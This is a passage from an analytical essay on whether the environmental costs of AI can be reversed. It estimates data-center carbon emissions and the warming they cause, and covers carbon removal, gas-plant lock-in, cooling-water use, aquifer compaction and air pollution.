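The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centers emit 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The world emitted 41.6 billion tonnes in 2024, so data centers' share was about 0.4%. The estimate covers the electricity that data centers use, but not making chips or constructing buildings. It also includes uses other than AI, such as streaming video and storing bank records.

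Nobody seems to have a good figure for AI's share of the 180 million tonnes, but power capacity allows a rough guess. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reported in November 2026 that AI data centers had grown tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts, out of about 120 gigawatts for all data centers. If emissions were proportional to capacity, AI's 14% share would be about 25 million tonnes a year, or 0.06% of the world's total. This could easily be too low, since ordinary data centers also run some AI and AI chips may be busier than other equipment. The full 180 million tonnes is a safer upper limit on emissions from running AI.

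To turn tonnes into degrees, climate scientists use a convenient regularity. Matthews, Solomon and Pierrehumbert (2012), in *Cumulative carbon as a policy framework for achieving climate stabilization*, showed that warming depends closely on the total amount of carbon people have ever emitted, with little regard to when they emitted it. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. For one year of data-center emissions, 0.18 billion tonnes, that gives

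0.18 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.00008°C,

with a likely range of about 0.00005°C to 0.00011°C. The models of Joos and colleagues lead to almost the same answer, 0.00009°C after a century. The whole world's emissions for 2024 come to about 0.02°C by the same method. At 180 million tonnes a year, data centers would take more than 12,000 years to warm the planet by one degree.

Data centers' emissions will rise above 180 million tonnes. Their electricity demand rose by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and Enlit, an energy-industry outlet, reports that demand from AI-focused centers rose by 50%. The power needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people are using AI more, and for tasks that need more power. In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centers' emissions would rise 70% by 2030. If they started from around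 180 million tonnes, that would bring them to about 300 million, a level the agency's 2025 forecast didn't reach until 2035. AI accounts for nearly three-quarters of the expected growth in electricity use, according to Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent*.

Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the IEA, in 2026, projected annual emissions of about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of emissions from the world's electricity. In a presentation, the IEA (2025) said the figure could reach 500 million. Even 25 years of emissions at 500 million tonnes a year would add only about 0.006°C of warming. The next section considers how much of this growth new power plants would make hard to reverse.

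The companies' own accounts also show emissions rising. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, although it had made its data centers more efficient and bought more renewable power. Microsoft's had risen 29% since 2020, largely because it was building infrastructure for AI. The paper also describes AI's environmental impacts as "potentially irreversible", but this refers mainly to the effects of AI spreading through farming, industry and other systems, not to its electricity use.

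A data center can be responsible for more carbon than its proportional share of the grid's emissions if it keeps an old coal plant running. In the United States, carbon emissions from power generation rose 4% in 2025 and coal generation rose 13%. Grist, an environmental news outlet, attributes this partly to data centers and partly to rising natural gas prices. Utilities in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of AI facilities, almost doubled their coal generation.

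Other estimates of AI's footprint have been far too high. The estimate that training one language model emitted 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide comes from a 2019 study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Masley explains that this was about 90 times too high, and that the corrected figure is a little over 3,000 kilograms. Google had searched through thousands of candidate designs using a small version of the task, but the study assumed that Google had trained every candidate at full size, on less efficient chips and in a less efficient data center than it actually used. Masley accepts that models have since grown to use very large amounts of energy, but he thinks the total means little without the number of people who use them.

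AI might also cut emissions elsewhere, for instance by helping to run power grids and buildings more efficiently. The IEA suggested in a 2025 presentation that these savings could outweigh what data centers emit, if companies and governments overcome the barriers to using AI in this way. But according to Eco-Business's summary of the 2026 report, AI's energy use has been growing faster than the use of AI for climate solutions. And when AI saves a tonne of emissions in a factory, the atmosphere contains less carbon than it otherwise would, which is what matters for the climate, but the tonne that a data center emitted is still there. Such savings are a reason to think that AI's benefits exceed its costs, not that the costs are reversible.

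These figures are good evidence for the argument from size, but they don't show that the carbon goes away. If humanity gets over AI's present emissions easily, it is because a change of 0.00008°C is very small, not because it is temporary. A much larger industry with the same kind of emissions would do lasting damage on a scale that mattered to everyone. So for carbon, step 1 holds for humanity only as long as the argument from size does.

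### Taking the carbon back out

A defender of step 1 can reply that people don't need to wait for nature to remove the carbon. If someone spills solvents in a river that would take a thousand years to clean itself, nobody calls the damage permanent, because people can clean it up. The defender can argue that the same reasoning applies to carbon in the air.

People can remove carbon dioxide from the air in several ways. They can plant forests. They can grow crops, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide from the smoke. They can spread crushed silicate rock on fields, which speeds up the natural weathering that slowly removes the gas. They can also build machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air for storage underground, a method known as direct air capture. The methods differ in how long they store the carbon, partly because forests, unlike rock, can burn and release it. According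 to the IPCC, removal can also help or harm water supplies, food production and biodiversity.

According to the IPCC, removing a tonne of CO2 lowers the amount in the air by about as much as emitting a tonne raises it, or by up to 10% less. A century after a tonne is emitted, only 41% of it is still in the air, but removing 0.41 tonnes would not be enough to undo the emission, because the ocean and the land hold most of the rest and release some of it when the concentration in the air falls. Returning the whole system to where it would have been requires removing roughly everything the power plant emitted.

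The technology industry could probably afford to remove the carbon that data centers emit. Direct air capture has generally cost hundreds of dollars a tonne. If reliable, long-lasting removal cost $500 a tonne, removing a year of data-center emissions would cost $90 billion. At $100 a tonne, it would cost $18 billion. By comparison, five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected them to invest 75% more in 2026.

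The main obstacle at the moment is a shortage of long-lasting removal to buy, rather than a lack of money. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a survey by an international group of researchers, estimated in its 2024 edition that people were removing about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. Newer methods, including direct air capture, removed about 1.3 million tonnes. At that rate, they would need almost 140 years to remove one year of emissions from data centers. These methods could grow, but they would have to expand more than a hundredfold just to keep up with data centers' 2025 emissions. Other industries want removal too, including airlines and cement makers, which have few good ways to stop emitting. If AI companies bought removal that an airline would otherwise have paid for, the total amount removed would not increase.

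Some AI companies buy carbon removal. Microsoft has been the largest corporate buyer, and it has signed contracts for far more than suppliers have removed so far. These contracts help a young industry borrow money and build plants, and may be the best support a buyer can give it. But the carbon stays in the air until a supplier removes it, and a supplier can go bankrupt first or find that its method stores less carbon than it hoped.

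Carbon removal is possible, and a rich industry could afford a good deal of it, but it is not yet likely at anything near the necessary scale. It is therefore a weak reason to give AI's emissions a low priority now. Cleaning up later would require a removal industry many times larger than today's, and people will presumably build one only if enough of them treat emissions as a high priority.

### What removal does not restore

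Many climate plans rely on overshoot, in which the world warms past a target, such as 1.5°C, and later cools back down to it by removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024), Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues found that bringing temperatures back down would reduce long-term risks, including sea-level rise, compared with leaving them at their peak. But the world would still be different from one that had never overshot. They also warned that the climate might respond more strongly to emissions than expected, and that people might need the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide as insurance, which they doubted people could count on having.

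The IPCC is confident that warming would gradually reverse, and that acidification at the ocean's surface would reverse too, if the world kept removing more carbon dioxide than it emitted. Sea level would take several centuries to millennia to reverse, even with very large removals, because the deep ocean releases its heat slowly. A coastal town that moved inland in 2100 would therefore not move back in 2150, even if carbon dioxide had returned to its earlier level by then. Carbon released by thawing permafrost also wouldn't return to the ground for centuries.

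Parts of the climate may not return to their earlier state even if carbon dioxide levels do. *General circulation and global heat transport in a quadrupling CO2 pulse experiment* describes how this can happen if part of the system passes a tipping point, or responds much more slowly than the carbon dioxide level changes. The usual example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. If it collapsed, lowering carbon dioxide to the level at which the collapse began might not restart it, because the circulation can be stable whether running or collapsed. The IPCC has medium confidence that it will not collapse abruptly before 2100.

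AI's 0.00008°C of warming is very unlikely to push the currents, or an ice sheet, past a threshold, but the harm would be enormous if it did. It is reasonable to multiply the small chance by the large harm, which gives AI a share of the expected damage roughly in line with its share of the warming. That share is small, but carbon removal can't repair this kind of damage, nor can it bring back any species that the warming drives to extinction.

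The clearest case of a loss that nobody can reverse is a person's death. In *The mortality cost of carbon*, a paper from 2021, the economist Daniel Bressler estimated how many people die for each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. He added deaths from heat and cold to a standard economic model of climate change and compared the outcome with and without some extra emissions in 2020. His central estimate was one additional death by 2100 for every 4,434 tonnes. Applied to data centers, that gives

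180,000,000 ÷ 4,434 ≈ 40,000 deaths

from one year's emissions. The rough guess of 25 million tonnes for AI facilities alone gives nearly 6,000.

These numbers are very uncertain. Bressler's low estimate is below zero, because milder winters also save lives, and his high estimate is three times the central one. The central estimate assumes about 4°C of warming by 2100, which is more than most forecasts now expect, and each extra tonne kills more people in a hotter world. With much stronger climate policy, Bressler's figure falls by about half, which would mean roughly 20,000 deaths for data centers. People may also adapt better than past data suggest, since many of those most at risk from heat will be able to afford air conditioning by the time the worst of it arrives. However, he counted only the direct effects of temperature, and including deaths from floods, storms, failed harvests and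 war would raise the estimates.

If the central estimate is roughly right, a 0.4% share could still mean tens of thousands of deaths, because climate change as a whole is so harmful. These deaths are statistical, so nobody will be able to name a person whom a particular data center killed. The victims will mostly live in hot, poor countries that have few data centers. Humanity can endure the loss, but removing the carbon or paying compensation later won't help the people who have already died.

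Since the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide peaks within about a decade and then persists, the harm it does depends heavily on when it is removed. A tonne taken out of the air within a year or two will have done almost no harm, but one taken out in 2080 will have contributed to every heat wave for half a century, and removing it will help only people alive after that.

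## Do new power plants for AI lock in future emissions?

New power plants for AI make future emissions likely, but not inevitable. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a gas plant will usually want to run it for decades, even if cleaner power gets cheaper. But it can still close the plant early, and carbon that is never emitted doesn't need to be removed. Step 1 of the argument from reversibility therefore looks stronger the easier it is for owners to close plants early.

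*Carbon lock-in* is the way long-lived equipment, contracts and institutions keep fossil fuels in use after cleaner options exist. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) used the idea to explain why industrial economies were slow to adopt technologies that seemed to save both carbon and money. He argued that technologies and institutions develop together and make each other harder to replace.

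### How lock-in works

Some lock-in is technical. A technology with an early lead attracts customers, its makers learn to produce it more cheaply, and the lower price attracts more customers. Unruh gives the example of the gasoline car, which in 1885 looked less promising than steam or electric cars because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. Once it was ahead, refineries, service stations and schools for mechanics grew up around it, and a rival had to compete with all of them as well as with the car.

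Much of a power plant's cost comes before it sells any electricity. After that, the owner mainly pays for fuel and upkeep. A new solar farm may produce power more cheaply than a new gas plant, but to replace an existing gas plant, it has to cost less, including construction, than that plant's fuel and upkeep alone. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) adds that pipelines and refineries are worth little without fossil fuels, so their owners also have reason to oppose a switch.

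Seto and colleagues write that institutional lock-in is usually deliberate. Companies that profit from fossil fuels lobby for favorable rules, which bring in money that can pay for more lobbying. Governments may also shield investors from risk. Power plants returned only 5–10% a year, but Unruh describes how public policy made them an attractive investment by making that return nearly certain.

Habits and social norms can also lock in demand for energy. People can be comfortable at a fairly wide range of temperatures, but Seto and colleagues report that the needs of computers and other electronics helped make 22°C standard in buildings. Keeping a building at that temperature all year takes a lot of heating and cooling.

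Unruh calls lock-in persistent but not permanent, and countries have escaped it before. After the oil embargoes of the 1970s, France invested so heavily in reactors that nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from 25% in 1980 to 75% in 2012. Britain faced the same embargoes, but its nuclear share rose only from 12% to 19%.

### Committed emissions

Researchers measure technical lock-in by estimating *committed emissions*, the carbon dioxide a plant will emit over its remaining life if it runs as expected. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates them for all the fossil-fuel equipment that existed in 2018, including vehicles and factories. That equipment and the power plants that companies were then proposing would together emit about 846 billion tonnes. At the time, the world could emit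 only 420 to 580 billion tonnes more and still have a 50–66% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C.

Such totals depend heavily on how long plants run. Seto and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's existing power plants would emit 307 billion tonnes if each ran for 40 years, but 98 billion if each ran for 20. Halving the lifetime cuts the total by more than half because many plants are already over 20 years old and would have to close at once.

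A gas plant can last several times as long as the equipment it powers. Technology companies generally spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts. Long-term power contracts often run for 10 to 20 years; Microsoft's 2024 deal to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, for example, is for 20. *'Committed' CO2 emissions jeopardize international climate goals, UCI-led study finds* (Bell, 2019) describes closing a fossil-fuel power plant after 25 years as some 15 years early, which implies a normal life of about 40 years.

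Suppose a gas plant opens in 2028 with a 15-year contract to power a technology company's data center. By 2043 the company will have replaced its servers two or three times, and it may leave. The plant could run for another 25 years, so its owner will look for another customer. If the plant is connected to the grid, the owner can sell power to anyone, and a plant built for AI may keep burning gas long after the company stops buying its power.

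### The gas build-out

Many technology companies are building their own gas plants to get data centers running sooner than if they waited for the grid. The research firm Cleanview has identified about 60 planned US data centers with a combined 97 gigawatts of on-site generation, according to *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026), an AFP story in Khaleej Times. That is roughly the combined capacity of all power plants in Mexico, and more than five times the 17 gigawatts of AI data centers operating worldwide in November 2026. Even on very conservative assumptions, the plants would emit more than 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with about 180 million now from all the world's data centers.

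Other counts are higher because they include more plants. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, includes off-site plants if they mainly serve data centers. Using that definition, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) reports 189 gigawatts in development in August, about half of all gas capacity that US companies were planning or building. In January the share was a little over a third, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Betting big on data centers, U.S. now leads world* (2026).

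*Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak 2026, Bloomberg) estimates that 99 proposed plants with 126 gigawatts of capacity would emit 318 million tonnes a year at typical rates of use. In *TT#15*, a newsletter that is very critical of the build-out, Nelder (2026) scales this estimate up to Global Energy Monitor's figure of 189 gigawatts and gets 447 million tonnes, although the same ratio gives 477 million. The highest estimate he cites is 662 million tons, or 45% of what the US power industry emits.

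Most of these plants don't exist yet. Only 16.9 of the 189 gigawatts that Global Energy Monitor counted were under construction in August, and Cleanview found about 2 gigawatts of on-site power in operation, most of it at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Permits are a stage between proposal and operation. Taft (2026), in *Gas-Fired Data Centers Could Emit More Greenhouse Gases Than Entire Nations*, used air permit documents for 11 data center campuses and found that their gas projects could emit more than 129 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, more than Morocco does.

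| Stage in 2026 | Size | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| All stages up to and including construction | 189 GW | Martos, for plants that mainly serve data centers |
| Air permit documents on file | Over 129 million tons a year from 11 campuses | Taft |
| Under construction | 16.9 GW | Martos |
| Operating | About 2 GW | Cleanview, for on-site plants only |

These rows come from different lists, so dividing one by another gives only a rough idea of what share of plans succeed. A single list shows a similar pattern. In June 2025, The Texas Tribune's *Developers propose more than 100 new gas power plants in Texas* (2025) reported 98 proposed projects, 33 with permits but no construction, and 4 under construction. Some of those plants were unrelated to data centers.

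A large project can advance quickly. A 7.5-gigawatt gas plant in Texas received its air permits in January 2026, and Amazon received construction permits in August for the data centers the plant will power. Satellite images then showed that crews had begun clearing the site. Heatmap's *How to Understand America’s Gigantic Natural Gas Buildout* (2026) reports that the plant would be the largest power plant of any kind in the United States.

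### Old coal plants

AI can also prolong emissions by keeping old coal plants in business. The rise in US coal generation in 2025 added 78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while a drop in gas generation avoided 23 million, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. The figures come from *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (2026), a report from the US Energy Information Administration. The agency attributes the growth in electricity generation to a hot summer, factories and data centers, and higher gas prices also helped coal. Not all of the 78 million tonnes can be attributed to AI, and nobody seems to know what share should be.

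U.S. Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued temporary emergency orders that stopped at least half a dozen coal plants from retiring. Yet Grist reports that these plants now run less than they did before President Trump returned to office, because cheaper power is available. One of them, the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, generated less electricity in three consecutive quarters than in the same quarters a year earlier. The rise in coal emissions came from other plants across the country.

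Keeping an old coal plant open for a few more years commits the world to much less carbon than building a gas plant expected to run for 40 years. The coal plant's owner has also usually recovered the cost of building it, so they lose less when it closes. But coal emits about twice as much carbon as gas for the same electricity, so delaying the closure still does harm.

### How much warming would the plants cause?

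If the plants on Cleanview's list emitted 200 million tonnes a year for 30 years, the total would be 6 billion tonnes. At the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that gives

0.2 × 30 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.003°C,

with a likely range of about 0.002°C to 0.004°C. The result changes in proportion to how many of the plants companies build and how long they run them:

| Share built | 10 years | 30 years | 40 years |
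|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.5 billion tonnes, 0.0002°C | 1.5 billion tonnes, 0.0007°C | 2 billion tonnes, 0.0009°C |
| Half | 1 billion tonnes, 0.0005°C | 3 billion tonnes, 0.0014°C | 4 billion tonnes, 0.0018°C |
| All | 2 billion tonnes, 0.0009°C | 6 billion tonnes, 0.003°C | 8 billion tonnes, 0.004°C |

Seto and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb from 2010 that gives a similar answer. Every 12 gigawatts of new gas plants commits the world to about a billion tonnes of CO2, so 97 gigawatts would commit it to about 8 billion. The 16.9 gigawatts already under construction for data centers would mean about 1.4 billion tonnes, or 0.0006°C of warming.

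Even the largest number in the table is far too small for humanity as a whole to notice, so the build-out doesn't overturn the argument from size. But at Daniel Bressler's central estimate of deaths per tonne, 6 billion tonnes would kill about 1.35 million people by 2100. That estimate is probably too high, partly because a tonne emitted in 2050 has less time to do harm before 2100 than the 2020 emissions he studied. Even a quarter as many deaths would be about 340,000.

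Committed emissions also differ from the emissions a plant adds to the world's total. Without an on-site gas plant, a developer might have powered the data center from the grid, which also burns gas and coal, or might never have built it. If an on-site plant replaces coal power, it may even reduce emissions for a while.

### The case that lock-in is weak

Many of the planned plants may never open. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) calls the plans "stunningly speculative", and Martos says it is nearly impossible to tell which proposals have a real chance. More than half of the data center projects have no named maker for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no start year. The three leading turbine manufacturers have backlogs of several years. Some proposals are duplicates, because a developer may ask for power in several places and build in only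 one.

The International Energy Agency seems to assume that many of these projects will fail. It forecasts that annual emissions from all the world's data centers will rise by only about 170 million tonnes by 2035, while Cleanview's 60 sites alone would emit over 200 million, though cleaner grids could offset some of the difference. Demand is hard to predict that far ahead. Gregory Gangelhoff, a consultant to utilities, told S&P Global that more power is clearly useful for the next three years but that there is "a lot of uncertainty" after 2030. He expects this to make companies more hesitant.

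Cancelling a plant before construction is the cheapest way to avoid its emissions, but owners can also close finished plants. *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals*, a 2019 study of coal plants worldwide, stresses that for both reasons, committed emissions "are not inevitable." American coal is an encouraging precedent. E&E News' *Coal is booming. Here's what it means for climate pollution* reports that pollution from US coal plants was 61% lower than in 2005, even after the rebound in 2025. But many of the closed plants were old, and gas plants that open in 2030 won't be old until the 2060s.

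A plant can also stay open but run less, as the coal plants under Wright's orders do. This is more likely for a plant on the grid, which sits idle whenever solar or wind power is cheaper. A data center needs electricity day and night, and without a grid connection it has few alternatives to its gas plant. Day and Chediak's estimate of a 20% rise in US power emissions assumes ordinary rates of use. If the plants ran at full capacity, the rise could be as much as a third.

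Some of the equipment is portable. xAI trucked mobile gas turbines to its data center in Memphis in 2024, and other developers are buying trailer-mounted generators and turbines designed for aircraft. An owner who can sell a turbine or use it elsewhere loses less by shutting down a site. Shutting it down may end the local air pollution, but it doesn't reduce total carbon emissions if the turbine burns just as much gas elsewhere. Small turbines and piston engines also tend to be less efficient than large modern plants, so they emit more carbon for the same electricity. Developers choose them because they arrive sooner, and engines now make up nearly a quarter of the gas capacity in development for data centers.

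Technology companies also pay for clean power. *Tech giants including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, and Microsoft acknowledge AI's strain* lists wind, solar, geothermal and nuclear among the energy sources they have emphasized, but adds that they have recently begun developing gas plants too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, now calls its goal of net-zero emissions by 2030 a "moonshot", and the newer geothermal and nuclear plants it has invested in aren't ready at the scale it needs. If these investments succeed, they could matter well beyond AI, because lock-in can favor clean energy as well as fossil fuels. Seto and colleagues describe how early support for renewables in Germany created an industry that could defend itself politically. A rich customer that buys the first, expensive units of a new kind of reactor may help create a similar industry. But gas plants would close only if someone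 decided to run the new reactors instead.

### Who pays when a plant closes early?

Seto and colleagues divide the cost of early closure into *stranded investment*, the construction cost that the owner hasn't yet recovered, and *stranded profit*, the money the plant would have made after that. Global Energy Monitor assumes that an efficient gas plant costs about $2,000 per kilowatt, or about $2 billion for a one-gigawatt plant. If the owner recovers that sum evenly over 20 years, closing the plant after 10 years strands half of it, about $1 billion. Closing it after 25 years strands only future profits, but by then the plant has emitted most of its carbon.

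Closing the plant after 10 years would still be a cheap way to avoid emissions. At the rate implied by Cleanview's figures, a one-gigawatt plant emits about 2 million tonnes a year, so closing it 30 years early would avoid about 60 million tonnes. The stranded $1 billion works out to about $16 per tonne avoided. Replacement power would add to that cost, but direct air capture costs hundreds of dollars a tonne. For coal plants, Seto and colleagues cite an estimate that a carbon price of up to $100 a tonne would make early replacement worthwhile.

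The owner has little reason to accept such a bargain, because the owner bears the loss while the benefit goes to people all over the world. The turbine shortage makes this worse, since owners who have paid top prices have more to recover. Data centers usually cost many times as much as the gas plants that power them, and their chips earn nothing without electricity. *Gas Power Plants for AI Data Centres Are a Risky Bet* (DeRochie, 2026) reports that when civil rights and environmental groups sued xAI over its turbines, the company replied that shutting them down would "inflict catastrophic harms" on its AI services. But a company that can afford such a data center can probably afford cleaner power for it, if it has enough time to arrange a replacement.

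Some of the loss would reach people who never chose the investment. DeRochie, who works for a group that campaigns against fossil-fuel investments by pension funds, points out that the fund behind the Canada Pension Plan has invested in xAI's data centers and in gas companies that hope to supply the industry. If those investments fail, 22 million Canadians share the loss. In the United States, a regulated utility can usually recover approved construction costs through its customers' bills, so households may go on paying for a plant that has closed. The Trump administration has a voluntary pledge for companies not to pass data center costs on to residential customers. The cost of an on-site plant is less likely to end up on household bills, but utility regulators have less say over whether a company builds one.

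Delay adds to all these costs. A developer who cancels a proposal loses what it spent on studies and permits, while one who closes a new plant may lose a billion dollars. A foundation or government that puts off dealing with AI's emissions because they are reversible may therefore find them much more expensive to reverse ten years later, when owners, lenders and customers depend on the plants.

### AI as infrastructure

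AI itself, and not only the power plants built for it, may become hard to give up. Robbins and van Wynsberghe (2022), in *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, argue that AI is turning into infrastructure, like roads or the electric grid. It is embedded in other services, and people rarely notice it until it breaks. Facebook relies on AI to sort and display what people see, and when it went down in 2021, many businesses in Ghana couldn't operate. Robbins and van Wynsberghe conclude that societies risk becoming locked into AI's physical requirements, including energy, minerals and water, before anyone knows how much environmental harm they cause.

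They argue by analogy and don't measure how dependent anyone is or how much carbon that dependence causes. They also don't claim that AI is worse for the environment than other industries. Their analogy suggests that a company can switch from gas to solar or nuclear power without asking its users to change anything, because people who use a chatbot, like people who turn on a light, don't see which power plant supplies it. But since the service is the same either way, users have little reason to demand the switch or pay extra for it.

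Dependence on AI could eventually matter more for the climate than the gas plants now planned. MIT Sloan reports a projection from En-ROADS, a climate simulator, that direct emissions from AI and data centers will warm the world by about a tenth of a degree by 2100. By the IPCC's coefficient, that much warming would take about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. This is about 3 billion tonnes a year for the rest of the century, more than 16 times what data centers emit now. The planned gas plants account for only a few percent of those emissions. The rest would have to come from decades of growing demand and new fossil-fuel plants to meet it. A country whose banks, hospitals and government offices depended on AI could still replace those plants with cleaner ones, but it could no longer cut emissions quickly by using less AI.

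## Do the water, air and land that AI uses recover?

Most of the water and air that AI uses recovers, and much faster than the climate. Water that evaporates in a data center's cooling system falls again as rain or snow, usually within a couple of weeks, and most of the pollution from a gas turbine clears within days. This is the strongest evidence for step 1 of the argument from reversibility. But aquifers can permanently lose storage capacity if people pump out too much water, some mines leak acid for centuries, and deaths from air pollution can't be reversed after the air clears.

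### Where the cooling water goes

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many data centers remove that heat by evaporating water. *Withdrawal* is all the water a data center takes from a river, an aquifer or a city's pipes, and *consumption* is the part that doesn't go back to the source. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, found that a typical large data center consumes 74% of what it withdraws. The figure for US public water supplies is about 12%, because most of the water people use at home goes down a drain, and a town downstream can use it again.

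Water that evaporates from a data center may fall as rain hundreds of miles away, in another river basin or in the sea, and the original basin then loses nearly all of it. The loss stops if the owner shuts down the data center or installs a cooling system that needs no water. The river has that water again the next day, and a reservoir refills after enough rain. Carbon dioxide is different because each year's emissions add to what is already in the air.

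### How much water data centers use

NGWA (2026), a groundwater industry trade association, estimates that US data centers used about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* cites an estimate that a 100-megawatt data center directly consumes about as much water as 2,600 households.

Power plants that supply data centers also use water for cooling. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) cites an estimate that this indirect consumption is about 12 times the direct amount, which would be roughly 200 billion gallons. The estimate includes evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, much of which would happen no matter who bought the electricity. Other studies that Cooley and Shimabuku reviewed have estimates as low as 2.4 times the direct amount.

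Data centers' direct water use is growing quickly. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that US data centers will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030, or 0.6–1.1% of all withdrawals by public water systems. Because so much of that water evaporates, it would make up 4–7% of the water those systems' customers consume. The projection assumes that data centers will use as much water per unit of computing as they did in 2024, and the totals could be half as large if cooling improves quickly. By comparison, farming accounts for about 70% of freshwater withdrawals worldwide.

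Both sides of the debate have spread misleading claims about water. Industry groups told California legislators that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku tested this claim on 65 data centers run by major technology companies and found that 91% withdrew more than the average large office building, which uses about 18,000 gallons a day. The median data center withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, and the three largest users averaged 3.1 million. However, these were probably all large sites, and the office figures date from 2012, so the industry's claim may still be true of small data centers.

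The Australian Science Media Centre's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns*, by contrast, overstated AI's use of electricity and water. It reported that AI-related electricity use could reach 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, and annual water use 9.3 trillion liters. The numbers come from *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026). But AI would account for only about 40% of that electricity, according to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, and other computing would use the rest. A proportional share of the water would be 3.7 trillion liters. The report's water estimate also includes water needed to generate electricity, so data centers would not draw all of it from local taps.

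### Local shortages

National totals don't show whether a town can supply a data center with water in August. Data centers need the most water on the hottest days, when everyone else does too. Han and colleagues report that their peak demand is often six times their average, and sometimes more than ten times. In Newton County, Georgia, a proposed data center requested 6 million gallons a day, which could have used up the county's spare supply. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the local water authority said. In Virginia, expanding one data center's supply from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available for other development, according to county records.

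Money can solve many of these shortages, but often slowly. A town in Wisconsin had less than 2 million gallons a day to spare when a developer asked for 1.2 million, and the developer paid over $100 million for upgrades. A water project in Indiana, partly for a data center, will take about six years and cost more than $1 billion. Some towns also need a new source of water, which can take 20 years to find and develop.

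Cooling a data center with air instead of evaporating water generally takes more electricity. At one company's planned sites in Louisiana, evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25–35% on the days when the grid is busiest. A developer that gives up evaporative cooling and burns more gas for the extra electricity saves the town water that rain would have replaced, but adds carbon dioxide that will stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Newer designs may avoid this trade-off, since ITIF describes emerging systems that use little or no water and cool better than older ones.

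### Aquifers that lose their storage

An aquifer holds water in the gaps between grains of sediment or in porous rock. The water's pressure helps hold up the ground above. When people pump water out, the pressure drops and the grains carry more of the weight. Sand and gravel mostly spring back when the water returns, but clay may not, because its grains are flat. USGS's *Aquifer Compaction due to Groundwater Pumping* compares them to dinner plates, which take up much more room jumbled in the sink than stacked in the cupboard. If the water falls to a record low, the grains slide into stacks. The land sinks, and refilling the aquifer later doesn't push the grains back apart.

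This happened in California's Sacramento Valley during the drought of 2020–2022. The earth science magazine Eos reports that the aquifers emptied and refilled with the seasons until about 2021, when parts of the valley suddenly began to sink by as much as 30 centimeters a year. Heavy rain between 2023 and 2025 hasn't brought the ground back up. Stacy Larochelle, the geophysicist who led the research, expects some parts of the aquifers will never recover.

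In the San Joaquin Valley, farther south, the land sank by an average of nearly an inch a year between 2006 and 2022. Stanford University's *Groundwater pumping drives rapid sinking in California* (2024) reports that California has enough surface water to refill key aquifers there and stop the sinking, but refilling them wouldn't restore the storage already lost. In the drought of 2007–2010 alone, California lost storage equal to a medium-sized reservoir, according to Water News Network's *Sinking Land Crushes California Groundwater Storage Capacity*. That loss is irreversible, but the state could pay to build a reservoir, which may be enough for people who only need somewhere to keep water.

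Madani (2026), in *Global Water Bankruptcy*, another United Nations University report, argues that many places can no longer recover. He defines water bankruptcy as a lasting condition in which people have used more water than nature replaces and done damage they can't realistically repair. Water stress still allows recovery. He writes that heavy pumping has contributed to sinking land across more than 6 million square kilometers, almost 5% of the world's land. His definition covers damage that is too expensive to repair as well as damage that is physically impossible to repair, but compacted aquifers are in the second group.

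There seems to be no documented case of a data center causing an aquifer to compact. Most data centers buy water from a public supplier, and few have their own wells. But the supplier may pump groundwater, and the National Ground Water Association notes that data centers are moving into rural communities that depend on it. A data center's contribution to compaction would also be hard to prove, because everyone who pumps from an aquifer helps to lower its water level, often over decades.

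Farms will usually contribute far more than data centers to the depletion of an aquifer. The median data center in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample withdraws about as much water as 45 acres of crops irrigated with three feet of water a year, and the one that uses the most withdraws about as much as 1,400 acres. That is very little in a valley with millions of irrigated acres, but one large data center could be enough to start permanent damage in a small aquifer whose water level is already close to its record low.

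### Air that clears

Power plants and diesel generators emit gases that form fine particles in the air, which contribute to heart and lung disease. Wind and rain remove most of these particles within days or weeks.

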